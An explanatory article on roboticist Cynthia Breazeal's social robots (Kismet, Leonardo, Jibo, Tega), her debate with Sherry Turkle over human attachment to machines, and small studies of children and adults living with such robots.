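# Cynthia Breazeal on social robots, human-AI relationships and AI literacy

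## Breazeal's case for sociable robots, from Kismet to the 2008 Singularity Summit

Cynthia Breazeal is an American roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the founders of the study of social robots. She built the robot head Kismet there in the late 1990s, received her doctorate in 2000 and later co-founded the company behind the home robot Jibo. As of late 2026, she is professor of media arts and sciences and Benesse Professor of Research in Education, director of the Personal Robots group at the MIT Media Lab, and founding director of RAISE, MIT's initiative for teaching people about AI. She is probably no longer MIT's dean for digital learning, a post she took up in February 2022 after MIT News announced it in *Cynthia Breazeal named dean for digital learning at MIT*. She still had the title in August 2025, according to MIT RAISE's *RAISE director Cynthia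 Breazeal named by TIME* (2025), and the MIT Media Lab's page *Cynthia Breazeal* still lists it. But that page is most likely out of date, because Boston Global Forum's *Cynthia Breazeal* (2026), a profile for a conference in May 2026, describes her as "former dean", and her 2026 speaker's biography for the AI Education Exchange omits the post.

Social robots interact with people through the signals people use with each other, such as gaze, tone of voice, gesture and facial expression. Much of the argument about them is about anthropomorphism, the human habit of attributing thoughts, feelings and intentions to things that aren't human. Some of it concerns embodiment, having a physical body in the room, as a robot does but a chatbot doesn't. (Breazeal's early papers use the word more loosely, and count animated characters on a screen as embodied.) Breazeal thinks designers should work with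 anthropomorphism. She thinks machines that operate among people should interact with them socially, and that relationships with these machines can do good if designers set limits. Her critics, above all her MIT colleague Sherry Turkle, think designers should be much warier of anthropomorphism.

### From insects to infants

As a graduate student under the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Breazeal worked on Hannibal, an insect-like robot with 19 moving parts and 60 sensory inputs, which went to Death Valley for a convention on planetary mini-rovers. Then, according to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, Brooks returned from a sabbatical and said he wanted to move beyond insects. His next project was Cog, a humanoid that would learn by interacting with the world, and Breazeal developed its stereo vision system. When NASA landed a rover on Mars in 1997, she wondered why robots had reached Mars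 but not people's everyday lives, and Kismet was her answer. She designed and programmed it with Brooks, Brian Scassellati and others, as American Scientist noted in a 2003 review of her book on the project, *Designing Sociable Robots* (2002).

The argument behind Kismet begins with how people explain behavior. Breazeal (2003) observed in *Toward sociable robots* that when a thing's mechanism doesn't make its behavior obvious, people often apply a social model to it, making sense of it as they would of a person or an animal. Even simple machines can prompt this. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, whose book *Vehicles* she cites, imagined carts with only a few sensors wired to their motors, and showed how readily an onlooker would call one cart timid and another aggressive. An insect robot picking its way around a rock is far more complex than these carts, and people readily treat it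 as something alive.

Breazeal then turns to computers. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (2003), she relies on Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found in numerous studies that people generally treat computers as they might treat other people. This was true of experts, lay people and even critics of computers. In *Designing Sociable Robots*, a short summary of her case that shares its title with the book, she wrote that over 70 studies in ten years supported this finding. Reeves and Nass argued that a social interface may be a universal one. Everyone has had a lifetime of practice in dealing with people, so nobody needs a manual. A robot with a face, a gaze and a voice can draw on that practice more fully than a desktop computer can.

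If people are polite to an ordinary computer, they evidently bring social habits to machines without encouragement. That doesn't show that adding a face makes a machine easier to use or better at its job. Breazeal's own survey of the field cites Takeuchi and Nagao, who added an expressive animated face to a dialogue system in 1993 and found that it helped new users get started but that the benefit was less pronounced over time. Breazeal calls humanoid robots only "arguably" well suited to the social interface. Settling the question would require studies of people who live with such robots for weeks or months.

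Beyond ease of use, Breazeal argued in *Toward sociable robots* that social skills help the robot itself function, because a robot that can engage people can use their help to do its tasks better, stay in working order and learn. She sorted social robots into four kinds by how far they do this. Socially evocative robots, such as toys, lead people to nurture them and read feelings into them, but their behaviour is shallow. Robots with a social interface, such as a museum guide with a face, use human cues to communicate. Socially receptive robots benefit from contact with people, for instance by learning a movement from a demonstration, but wait for a person to begin. Sociable robots have internal goals that only interaction with people can satisfy, so they start the exchange themselves. Kismet belonged to this last kind, and Breazeal wrote that "one does not use Kismet to perform a task".

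The model for such a robot was an infant with its caregiver. A baby can do almost nothing, yet adults talk to it as though its noises had meaning, slow down when it looks overwhelmed, and teach it a great deal in the process. Breazeal wanted a robot that could prompt the same behaviour in adults. In *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, Breazeal and Scassellati write that such a robot must convey intentionality, which means that people who interact with it must see it as having beliefs, desires and intentions.

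The condition concerns the human's belief and doesn't require the robot to have any beliefs or desires. Breazeal has been clear that Kismet was not conscious and had no feelings. When she puts "emotion" in quotation marks in her papers, she means an analogy to emotions in animals and people. Turkle would attack this step, although she and Breazeal were on good terms. *Toward sociable robots* thanks Turkle in its acknowledgements for "many useful and enjoyable conversations" about human relationships with interactive technologies.

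### How Kismet worked

Kismet was a head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with no arms or wheels. Of its 21 independent movements, three steered the eyes, three moved the neck, and fifteen moved the features of the face, including the eyebrows, eyelids, lips and ears. It had four cameras. The visitor wore a microphone, and software classified the visitor's tone of voice as approval, prohibition, a bid for attention, comfort or neutral speech. Kismet did not process the meaning of words and replied in babble.

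Three drives set Kismet's goals: a social drive to engage people, a stimulation drive to engage toys, and a fatigue drive that makes it rest now and then. Breazeal describes a drive as a quantity that, like hunger, grows while nothing satisfies it. The drive is in balance in the middle of its range. Too little of the right stimulus pushes it toward an under-stimulated state, and too much toward an overwhelmed one. A person's presence therefore isn't enough to satisfy the social drive, since someone who leans right into the cameras pushes it toward the overwhelmed state. The fatigue drive works differently because its purpose is to shut the world out for a while. When it passes a threshold, the robot "sleeps" and all three drives return to balance.

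Drives change slowly and give the robot something like a mood. Emotions come and go within seconds. They start from releasers, a term Breazeal borrows from the study of animal behaviour for routines that each detect one meaningful condition. A releaser's result depends on context. For example, a colourful toy at a comfortable distance counts as desired when the stimulation drive is active, but as undesired when the social drive is active. Each releaser above its threshold then gets three numbers between −1250 and +1250: arousal for how stirring the condition is, valence for how favourable it is, and stance for whether it calls for approach or withdrawal.

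The psychologist James Russell had mapped facial expressions using only two dimensions, arousal and pleasantness. Breazeal added a third, stance, because anger and fear are very close together on Russell's map, so a small error could trigger the wrong response. Anger typically goes with attack, and fear with escape.

The numbers go to emotion processes for joy, anger, disgust, fear, sorrow, surprise, interest, boredom and calm. Each process covers a region of the three-dimensional space, takes in only the numbers that suit its region, and computes how well they fit. The software adds to this fit a constant that makes some emotions easier to trigger than others, and a bonus for the emotion already active, which stops the robot from flickering between two. A decay term returns the emotion to its resting level. The strongest process alone controls the face. An earlier version of the system averaged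 everything instead. When the robot was tired and a threatening toy appeared, the low arousal of fatigue cancelled the high arousal of the threat, and the robot did nothing to protect itself.

The winning emotion supplies a single point in the space, and the point has to become a face. Breazeal designed nine complete facial postures for this purpose. Six sit at the ends of the three axes, for example a surprised face at high arousal and an unhappy one at negative valence. The remaining three are for intense anger, fear and disgust, which have features of their own (a snarl, a grimace, a lip curled on one side). The software blends them:

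face = C_arousal + C_valence + C_stance

C_arousal = α·P_high + (1 − α)·P_low

C_valence = β·P_positive + (1 − β)·P_negative

C_stance = F + (1 − δ)·(γ·P_open + (1 − γ)·P_closed)

Each P is one of the postures, and α, β and γ are weights between 0 and 1 that depend on where the point lies along each axis. F adds the three special postures. Each has a weight that is greatest when the point is at that posture's position and decreases linearly with distance, and δ is the sum of those weights. Far from all three, δ is zero and the stance term is an ordinary mixture of an open and a closed face. Close to the fear posture, δ approaches one and the terrified grimace replaces that mixture. Because the blend is continuous, Kismet could show slight unease as well as terror in real time.

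Suppose a visitor is showing Kismet a toy from a good distance. The stimulation drive is in balance, and the robot's face is alert and mildly pleased. The visitor then pushes the toy up to the robot's eyes and shakes it. This activates the releaser for a threatening toy, to which Breazeal assigns an arousal of 1200, a valence of −1000 and a stance of −1000. Only fear matches all three values, so fear becomes the active emotion. If the weights vary linearly along each axis, α is 0.98 and β and γ are both 0.1, so the face is almost entirely the high-arousal, negative, withdrawing one, with the fear grimace added if the point lies close enough to it.

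Each of Kismet's emotions has two thresholds, a lower one for showing the emotion and a higher one for acting on it, so Kismet looks frightened before it acts on the fear. Most people who see the frightened face will pull the toy back. The fear then decays within seconds, while the stimulation drive, which the intense stimulus had been pushing toward the overwhelmed end, returns to balance more slowly. If the visitor keeps shaking the toy, fear crosses the second threshold, and Kismet closes its eyes and turns its head away. If the visitor puts the toy away for good, the drive drifts toward the under-stimulated end, and Kismet's expression changes from bored to sorrowful, which Breazeal intended to bring the person back.

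Kismet was a head on a table, so it could do little about its surroundings. It controlled how near and how fast things came mainly by using its face to influence the behaviour of the person in front of it. The same displays also drew people to the range at which its cameras worked best. In *Robot in Society* (1999), Breazeal gives emotion a similarly practical role more broadly. She claims that synthetic emotions bias the robot's attention, motivation, behaviour, learning and movement, and that the robot can influence the people around it by expressing them.

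This is clever, but more limited than the comparison with an infant suggests. Breazeal and her colleagues wrote every releaser by hand, chose the numbers and tuned the thresholds by trial. Kismet's distress did not change through learning, as a baby's does. In the original argument, the benefit of such a robot was that people could teach it, but in the 2003 account that teaching is still to come. The table of Kismet's emotional responses lists the function of joy as "eventually" to reinforce behaviour and that of sorrow as "eventually" to discourage it. Kismet did demonstrate that a fairly small set of rules can produce changing facial expressions that people can follow and act on.

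### Leonardo and the false-belief test

Kismet could respond to a person's face and voice, but it had no representation of what the person knew, a serious lack in a robot meant to help people. In her 2005 essay *Designing Socially Intelligent Robots*, Breazeal treats social and emotional intelligence as fundamental to personal robots. By then her group had a more ambitious robot, Leonardo, a furry creature two and a half feet tall with about sixty motors. Stan Winston Studio, a film-effects company, made Leonardo's body, which was meant to look young and fanciful so that people would treat the robot as they would a child or a pet.

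The group used Leonardo to work on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. In the standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is. Children of four or five tend to point to the basket, where Sally thinks it is. To answer correctly, the child has to distinguish what Sally believes from what is true.

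Leonardo faced a practical version. One man wants cookies, another wants crackers, and each snack is in its own locked container. While the first man is away, the second swaps the contents. The first man comes back and tries to open the container where he last saw the cookies. A robot that tracked only where the snacks actually were would conclude that he wants crackers and help him get them. Leonardo instead opened a container that held cookies.

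Leonardo worked out what people believed and wanted by reusing the software behind its own perception and actions. From its sensors, the robot built a record of where each object was and when it had last been seen. It built a similar record for each person in the room, using only the sensor data about what was in that person's view. When the first man left, his record stopped updating, so it still showed the cookies in their old place while the robot's own record changed. To interpret the man's actions, the software matched them to something Leonardo could do itself, then inferred what goal they would serve for somebody with the man's record of the world. Pulling at the container where the cookies had been would make sense for someone who wanted cookies and believed they were still there. The robot then looked up the cookies' real location in its own record. Psychologists call this idea simulation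 theory, which holds that people understand others partly by running their own mental processes with the other person's inputs.

Leonardo's performance is quite impressive as engineering. Children pass the test by predicting where someone will look, but the robot also used the man's mistake to work out what he wanted and then gave it to him. When a four-year-old passes, the result is evidence about the child's mind because nobody built the answer in. Leonardo's designers gave it separate records for separate people, so its pass confirms that those records worked in a room with a few known objects and actions. It doesn't show that the robot could cope with a lie, a rumour or a person who had forgotten. It also doesn't bear on whether Leonardo understood or felt anything, just as Kismet's grimace doesn't show that Kismet was afraid.

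### The Singularity Summit of 2008

Breazeal presented Leonardo at the Singularity Summit on 25 October 2008, at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose, to an audience interested in the technological singularity. This is the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge set out the idea in a 1993 paper, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil, Tyler Emerson and the investor Peter Thiel founded the yearly summit in 2006. Its host was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied the benefits and risks of advanced AI.

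David Wood, who was in the audience, wrote about the event on his blog the next day in *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008). He reports that Breazeal drew spontaneous applause partway through her talk with a video of Leonardo. The video showed the robot acting on its beliefs about what various people believed, including beliefs it could work out were false. According to Wood, Breazeal explained that until recently robotics had been about robots interacting with things, as in car factories. She said her own robots interact with people in order to do things, and have to be profoundly social because humans are, which is why Leonardo uses facial expressions and other body language.

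Most of the programme was about how fast technology would advance. Vinge stood by his old forecast that the singularity would come by 2030, "barring major human disasters". Kurzweil argued that any technology, including medicine, starts to progress exponentially once it becomes an information science, and he extended his graphs to 2007. Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to hold until at least 2020. Dharmendra Modha of IBM expected to simulate a whole human brain at full speed by 2018. The journalist John Horgan dissented. He listed fields where progress had stayed flat, such as nuclear fusion and gene therapy, and complained that believers in the singularity talked more like preachers than scientists. The other speaker on robots in Wood's account was Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks,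 who spoke about robots taking over the work of waitresses, drivers and teachers.

Kurzweil and Horgan were arguing about how fast machines gain ability. Breazeal, whose subject was robots that work with people, talked about which abilities a machine needs to be useful around them, and her point would hold whether progress was exponential or flat. A faster processor would not have enabled Leonardo to work out that the man at the wrong container wanted cookies. Somebody first had to decide that a robot should keep track of what people have and haven't seen.

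It is unclear from these accounts whether Breazeal believed in the singularity. Wood attributes no forecast to her and no opinion on machines that outstrip human intelligence, and Modha (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008*, only lists her among the speakers. A few lines from a blogger are weak evidence about what she left out of her talk, so they don't show that she was a sceptic. Accepting the invitation, as Horgan also did, doesn't show that she was a believer, and neither does appearing in Doug Wolens's 2012 documentary *The Singularity*.

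Wood reports Vinge saying that hundreds of thousands of people around the world were bringing the singularity closer, mostly without realising it, because each improvement in their own fields brought its own benefit. His example was better interfaces between humans and computers.

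## Whether machines should invite attachment

Six months before the Singularity Summit, Breazeal had presented her robots at MIT alongside the much more sceptical Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist who has spent some five decades studying how computers affect people's understanding of themselves. They appeared at the Cambridge Science Festival on 29 April 2008, according to an announcement that Shaw-Garlock (2008) posted the day before. MERLOT's *Sociable Robots* summarises the recording. Breazeal described a robot that coached dieters at home and a robotic teddy bear that let a grandparent play with the grandchildren from afar. Turkle warned that people were growing attached to such machines and imagining that the machines cared about them.

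Turkle calls Breazeal a friend. They have taught classes together, and in 2001 they ran a study of how children respond to robots. Both accept that people become attached to social robots. Breazeal wants designers to use the attachment for people's benefit, while Turkle thinks doing so exploits a human weakness.

### Breazeal's case for relational AI

In June 2014, shortly before offering her first commercial robot to the public, Breazeal complained in Robohub's *Why social robots will change your life* that technology treats people like technology. It beeps, interrupts conversations and pushes information at people who don't want it. Her deeper objection was that information is often not enough to change what people do, because "things have to matter to us". Teachers and carers know this and get results through personal attention, which she calls "high touch". A patient with diabetes, for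 example, may know exactly what to eat and still need somebody to take an interest in whether they eat it.

Breazeal uses the term "relational AI" for AI that builds a supportive relationship with a person over time. In a conference talk reported by UVA Darden, she contrasted it with Siri and Alexa, which carry out tasks in brief encounters. She said relational AI would "understand us as people and treat us as people", and a social robot should feel like "a someone rather than a something". She used the same phrase to the American Psychological Association in 2018, according to The Verge's *They welcomed a robot into their family, now they're mourning its death* (2019).

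Breazeal's reasoning is that people put more into what they care about. In Worth's *Cynthia Breazeal on The Personal Side of Robots*, she said that "when you care, you invest yourself into it" and keep coming back. Learning to read or managing an illness takes months, so a tool that people abandon after a week does little good, however accurate it is. But she also says that a robot's social side has little effect on an activity with no social or emotional element. She made this point in an interview that the podcast Pioneers of AI released on 11 June 2025, transcribed in Masters of Scale's *How to build robots that can live alongside us*.

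She also thinks the bond between people and robots is of its own kind. Her example is Tega, a furry robot that plays word and story games with young children. Her group made Tega a playmate instead of a tutor so that teachers wouldn't feel it was competing with them. She compares it to a dog that has become very smart. She says children could make mistakes in front of it without embarrassment and knew it wasn't like their human friends. Engadget's *Robots need to make us happy and know when we're sad* reported that in 2015 she ranked the bond below the one with a dog and above the one with a microwave. Turkle's summary of Breazeal's position puts it above pets and below people. Breazeal also doesn't want robots to pass for human, and says she has never seen a more humanlike design lead to better outcomes.

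Breazeal argues that society can't train enough professionals to meet the demand for teaching, mental health care and help with chronic disease. When people object that robots will replace humans in such work, she answers that "there aren't even enough people". She also says a robot can get assisted living residents talking to one another. Breazeal, Ostrowski and colleagues likewise argued in *Designing Social Robots for Older Adults* (2019) that social robots can foster connectedness.

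The shortage is a good argument for robots where people would otherwise get no help, but it's less persuasive for a robot that a well-off family buys for its kitchen. The argument also depends on the machine remaining a supplement, but an understaffed nursing home that buys robots may feel less pressure to hire.

### Turkle's criticism

In December 2017 the Washington Post published Turkle's essay about Breazeal's home robot Jibo, *Why These Friendly Robots Can't Be Good Friends to our Kids*, which Valley News reprinted. Turkle (2017) argued that people love what they nurture, so a robot that asks a child to teach it or look after it will win the child's attachment. The more the child helps, the more mutual the relationship seems. But the robot was never born and knows nothing of pain or death, so in her view it can't understand the child or care about it. "Simulated thinking may be thinking,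 but simulated feeling is never feeling," she wrote. Her argument is also an objection to the basic design of the infant-like Kismet.

She cites as evidence the 2001 study, in which 60 children aged 8 to 13 met Kismet and the humanoid robot Cog. The children saw the robots as "sort of alive" and asked whether the robots loved them. When Kismet was out of order, Breazeal told an 8-year-old boy what it was made of and how long it had taken to build, but he still insisted that it was "sleeping with his eyes open, just like my dad does". Another 8-year-old decided that Kismet had stopped talking to him because it liked his brothers better. A 12-year-old boy who couldn't get a response forced his pen into Kismet's mouth.

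These scenes are good evidence that children attribute feelings to robots and that a malfunction can hurt the children. Turkle also worries that such relationships get in the way of children's empathy for people. The scenes can't establish that, because they don't cover how the children treated other people afterwards.

Roboticists often answer that children have always had dolls and imaginary friends. Turkle replies that the child decides what part a doll plays. A girl who has broken her mother's crystal can work through her guilt by putting her Barbies in detention. A sociable robot appears to have needs of its own, which the child tries to meet. One nine-year-old told Turkle that you don't play with a Furby, a talking toy, but "sort of hang out with it". Pets have needs too, so Breazeal's comparison with animals is better than the one with dolls. But a neglected dog suffers, and Turkle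 asks what children learn about empathy from feeling bad about neglecting something that feels nothing.

She also worries about what people come to expect of each other. At the 2008 event she described a graduate student who would gladly have traded her boyfriend for a robot that acted in a caring way. Turkle (2018), in *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, recalled a 16-year-old who saw the appeal of a computer companion because people had disappointed her so much. Turkle says she has watched people go from thinking a robot might be good for a lonely old person to thinking it might be better than human company, because they need not fear losing it. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she said in Truthout's *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (2026).

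That interview was about Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy*, which came out in September 2026 and deals largely with chatbots. The New Republic's *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (2026) retells an episode from the book in which her research associate fed her memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play her mother, who died in 1968. The replies were full of clichés, and Turkle knew that nobody was there. She still couldn't stop looking at the screen, and kept asking questions such as why her mother had left her father. This is one person's experience, but few people could have been better prepared to resist the chatbot's pull.

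At an MIT lecture on AI toys on 26 October 2026, Turkle said that AI is "de-skilling" children, meaning that they lose the ability to deal with other people. *Children, AI, and chatbots* (Daniel, 2026) also quotes her as saying that "this use of the first person in chatbots has got to go". She considers it one cause of the de-skilling and wants companies to stop giving the impression that somebody is speaking.

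### Jibo in people's homes

This dispute spread beyond universities with Jibo, a plastic tabletop robot 11 inches tall, with a swivelling body, a round screen for a face and no arms or legs. It recognised members of the household, turned to greet them and cooed when they petted it. Breazeal's company offered it on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo in 2014 and took $3.6 million in advance orders, according to Xconomy's *Jibo's Last Dance, and the Social Robot's Hope for the Afterlife*. Venture capital brought the total to more than $70 million.

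The first Jibo robots reached customers in September 2017, after long delays, and went on public sale a month later for $899. By then Amazon and Google were selling smart speakers that did more and cost far less. A Wired reviewer calculated in *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* that Jibo cost 18 times as much as some of them. Time put it on its cover as one of the year's best inventions, but other reviews were bad, and many buyers were angry that it could do only a small part of what the campaign had promised. The company laid off staff within months, closed in November 2018 and sold its assets to an investment firm, SQN Venture Partners. Its former head of security, Rich Sadowsky, told Xconomy that the company had succeeded in making the robot cute and was on the way to making it useful.

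Breazeal says the company tried to design the relationship responsibly. If someone asked Jibo about religion, for example, it would answer that it was just a robot, that it thought people were awesome, and that this was an important topic to discuss with another person. This rule is sensible and easy to build, and it fits Breazeal's view that social robots should send people back to each other.

But the rule limited only what Jibo would talk about, not how much its design invited affection. In 2015 Breazeal had said that robots should never show "false emotion", meaning emotion they don't feel. Yet Jibo's writers had it tell people that it had a heart, "well, not a real heart", and feelings, "well, not human feelings". The company wrote on its website that "he loves to be around people". Adults may take this as a joke, but Turkle doubts that small children can. Another option is to limit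 time with the robot. RoboKind, which makes Milo, a robot for autistic children, recommends sessions of 30 minutes, three to five times a week, partly out of concern that children could become too attached, according to WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'*.

Jibo's company also did little to prepare for the robot's shutdown. The Wired reviewer found that it never emailed customers to say it was closing, and its last message to him advertised a discount. Dozens of former employees volunteered a weekend to write Jibo a goodbye speech and a last dance. In March 2019 some owners heard the robot announce that its servers would soon shut down and thank them "very, very much for having me around".

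Many were distraught. An eight-year-old girl named Maddy, who used to talk to her grandfather's Jibo for hours, wrote to the company that she would save it if she had enough money. Christal White, a Texan who had planned to move the robot to the spare bedroom because it interrupted her calls, said her heart broke. The Wired reviewer, who had helped care for his mother through dementia, watched Jibo's functions fail one by one and felt he owed it "a little hospice". *Death of a Robot* studied how people mourned Jibo and other discontinued robots on Twitter. Participants read the messages with identifying details removed and judged what kind of thing had died. They thought most of the messages were about humans.

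The servers in fact stayed on because NTT Disruption, part of a Japanese telecommunications group, bought Jibo and kept it running for existing owners. When NTT Disruption also closed in 2023, Bartneck declared the robot finished in *Jibo is dead (again)*. MIT had kept a licence for research, and MIT Media Lab's *Jibo Community Social Robot Research Platform @Scale* (2026) is the programme for a July 2026 tutorial on building new interactions for Jibo.

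The grieving owners are self-selected. About 600 of the several thousand people who had bought the robot belonged to a Facebook group when The Verge reported on them, and nobody knows how many of the others had stopped using theirs. Nothing in these stories suggests that Jibo had turned its owners away from other people. Maddy's grandfather enjoyed it partly because it delighted his grandchildren.

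The shutdown does show that a company can end such a bond without asking either the owner or the robot's designer. A company can also sell the bond along with the robot's patents. NTT Disruption's president told The Verge, in *Jibo, the social robot that was supposed to die, is getting a second life* (2020), that the firm had been looking for a company able to create "long-lasting, trust-based relationships with humans". People lose friends and pets too, but a friend's affection can't be sold to a new owner. Makers seem to owe their customers at least what the Wired reviewer proposed: clear notice, time to prepare and a way to get their data back. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots (programs people talk to for company or emotional support), filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that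 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale that included users' intimate chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named the winning bidder for its platform and said that the platform would keep running under new ownership.

### Where Breazeal and Turkle part

Breazeal shares some of Turkle's concerns. In the 2025 interview she said that people who don't understand AI can rely on it too much, and that machines could manipulate them socially and emotionally without their noticing. She thinks large benefits balance these dangers if designers act responsibly.

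Breazeal and Turkle still disagree about whether users know what they are dealing with. Breazeal says that the children who played with Tega had "no confusion in their minds", whereas the boy in Turkle's account heard how Kismet worked and still thought it was asleep. A researcher who has watched several hundred children with robots reports something in between in MIT Media Lab's *Making new robot friends*. Children treat robots as social beings, but not quite as they treat people, pets or computers. One boy who had just learned that a human was controlling the robot still wanted to teach the robot, not the researcher, to make a paper aeroplane. Adults do much the same. A Jibo owner told The Verge that he felt a twinge at leaving the robot alone all day, "even though I know that makes no sense". Breazeal is probably right that most people would correctly say what a robot is if asked, but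 Turkle seems right that knowing this doesn't stop them from responding as if someone were there.

They also disagree about whether the machine brings people closer together or drives them apart. Breazeal can point to the teddy bear that connects a grandparent with a grandchild, and Turkle to the teenager who has given up on people. Both surely happen, and which is more common will depend on the design and the user. A robot that starts a conversation in a residents' lounge is very different from one that keeps a lonely person company in a bedroom. Anecdotes can't show how often each outcome occurs. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much time people spend with others before and after they get the machine, and compare them with people who never got one.

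The last disagreement is about remedies. Breazeal relies on careful design, with boundaries like Jibo's, and on teaching people what AI is. Turkle thinks some features should be removed, starting with the chatbot's "I". Companies have withdrawn products for children before. In 2017 Mattel dropped Aristotle, a voice assistant for the nursery, after a campaign that Turkle had joined, although the main complaint was about privacy. Removing the first person from a chatbot would be fairly simple but would do little to prevent attachment to robots. Kismet spoke only babble, and children still asked whether it loved them. To meet Turkle's objection in a robot, designers would have to give up the eye contact, appealing face and requests for help that largely define what Breazeal means by a sociable robot.

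## What experiments show about living with social robots

Breazeal and Turkle disagree partly about questions of fact, and researchers have run experiments on several of them. Breazeal's group ran many of these studies, mostly on robots it had built or on Jibo, which came from the company she founded. Most studies were small, and few followed people for more than two months.

### What children take a robot to be

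Turkle's stories about Kismet come from a study that also included something close to an experiment. In the study, described by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, each of the 60 children spent about 20 minutes alone with a robot. Thirty played with Cog, and afterwards its chief developer, Brian Scassellati, showed them how it worked. They saw the computers that ran it and the monitors showing its camera images, and took turns controlling its movements. The researchers had expected this to weaken the children's sense that Cog was sentient, but it had very little visible effect. Blair, who was nine, had said Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After moving it herself, she said it "felt more alive", and she thought the loss of its broken arm had hurt its feelings.

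The study was exploratory and had no comparison group of children who played with Cog without hearing the explanation. Turkle and her assistant Olivia Dasté, who did the analysis, give the children's ages as 8 to 13, but several of the children they describe were between five and seven, when believing that a toy is alive is less surprising. Some of the older children themselves saw limits to Cog as a friend. Steven, 13, said Cog could be a friend but not a good one, because it had no heart and couldn't feel pain. His friend Philip agreed that it could have "a broken eye, but not a heartbreak".

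In *Assessing Children's Perceptions and Acceptance of a Social Robot*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) tried to measure how young children see a robot without relying on what they can put into words. They gave children a line with a picture of a woman at one end (position 1) and a table at the other (position 10). The children arranged eight pictures in between, including a baby, a cat, a computer and Tega, the furry robot they had just played with. In one study, 86 children aged 3 to 8 did this after one session of about 20 minutes. On average, they put the baby at 2.5, the cat at 4.7, Tega at 4.8 and the computer at 7.6, so they placed the robot almost level with the cat.

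In another study, 49 children aged 4 to 7 met Tega about once a week for eight sessions. They placed it at 6.2 near the start and 6.0 at the end, not a significant change. They put Tega further from the woman than the other group had, probably because it ran on its own, whereas a person had operated it remotely for the other group. Its body was the same and its activities were similar in both studies, so Kory-Westlund and Breazeal think the remote operator made it more responsive and therefore more humanlike. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups were made up of different children.

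Kory-Westlund and Breazeal conclude that the children did not confuse the robot with a human. That seems right, and it fits Breazeal's remark that children who played with Tega had no confusion in their minds. But the conclusion doesn't answer Turkle's worry that children think the robot cares about them. A child could put Tega's picture next to the cat's and believe that both love her. When the researchers asked several children why they had put the pictures where they did, the children shrugged.

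### Whether a toy can sway children

Children might understand that a toy is a toy and still follow its lead. Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, tested this with My Friend Cayla, a commercial talking doll that can't see or move. Forty children aged 4 to 10 watched five short videos and said whether the behaviour in each was OK. Two of the questions were moral (teasing and hitting another child), and three were about conventions, such as standing up during story time. The children then answered again, 14 of them with no partner, 14 after hearing an adult's answer, and 12 after hearing the doll's, which a researcher supplied through a phone app. The adult and the doll always said that the behaviour was OK.

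The adult had more influence overall. Compared with children who had no partner, those with the adult changed significantly more of their answers about conventions, but not about morals. Those with the doll changed significantly more of their answers about morals, but not about conventions. This surprised the researchers, because children usually hold more firmly to moral rules than to conventions.

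Next, the researcher gave 31 of the children a box, told them not to look inside, and left for five minutes. Once a minute the adult or the doll encouraged them to look. Eight children opened the box, and six of those were with the adult. The children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, and some told it off. "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," one boy said, and he moved the box further away.

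The moral result is tentative because it depends on 12 children, two questions and one session. Williams and colleagues also suggest that some children may just have been testing how the doll would react. The doll's effect on moral answers was statistically significant and the adult's wasn't, but this doesn't establish that the two effects differed.

The children's ratings of the doll's intelligence and truthfulness did not correlate with whether they followed it. A boy called Avery rejected every one of its answers, then told the researchers that it always told the truth. This is a problem for both Turkle's interviews and Breazeal's picture-sorting, since they treat what children express about a robot as a guide to their relationship with it.

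Better evidence that robots can sway children comes from outside Breazeal's group. *Children conform, adults resist* (2018) tested how people respond to social pressure from a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged 7 to 9 conformed to the robots. Adults resisted them, although they did give in to pressure from other people.

### Robots as coaches

At MIT in 2008, Breazeal described a robot dieting coach called Autom. It sat on a counter and had a moving head and eyes, a voice and a touch screen. Once or twice a day it asked the user about food and exercise, offered advice and made small talk. It also asked two questions a day about how well the user thought the two of them were working together. If the answers got worse from one four-day stretch to the next, the software went into a "repair" state, in which the robot talked about its relationship with the user.

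In *Robots at Home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) gave the robot Autom to a third of 45 people who were trying to lose weight. Another third got a computer with the same software and touch screen, and the rest got a paper log. Participants could stop after four weeks or go on to six. Those with the robot used it for 50.6 days on average (some carried on after the study period ended), compared with 36.2 days for the computer and 26.7 for the paper log. They also reported a closer "working alliance", a term from psychotherapy for the trust and shared purpose between therapist and patient.

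But the three groups lost almost the same weight: 2.2% of body weight with the robot, 2.0% with the computer and 2.4% with paper. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this, because they expected longer use to affect weight only much later. That is plausible, since most dieters regain what they lose, but the six-week trial was too short to test it. The test statistics also imply that the comparison of days used covered only about 33 of the 45 people. So the trial supports Breazeal's view that people persist longer with a machine they care about, but it doesn't show whether they end up healthier.

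Jibo has also been tested as a well-being coach. In *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing* (2020), Jeong, Alghowinem and colleagues, including Breazeal, put the robot in the dormitory rooms of MIT undergraduates. In seven sessions of three to six minutes each, it guided students through exercises such as writing down three things that had gone well. Of the 42 students who enrolled, 35 finished, taking 12 days on average. Their score on a standard well-being questionnaire rose from 21.3 to 26.0, and their mood and readiness to change also improved. In interviews, they said they appreciated the robot's companionship but worried about privacy.

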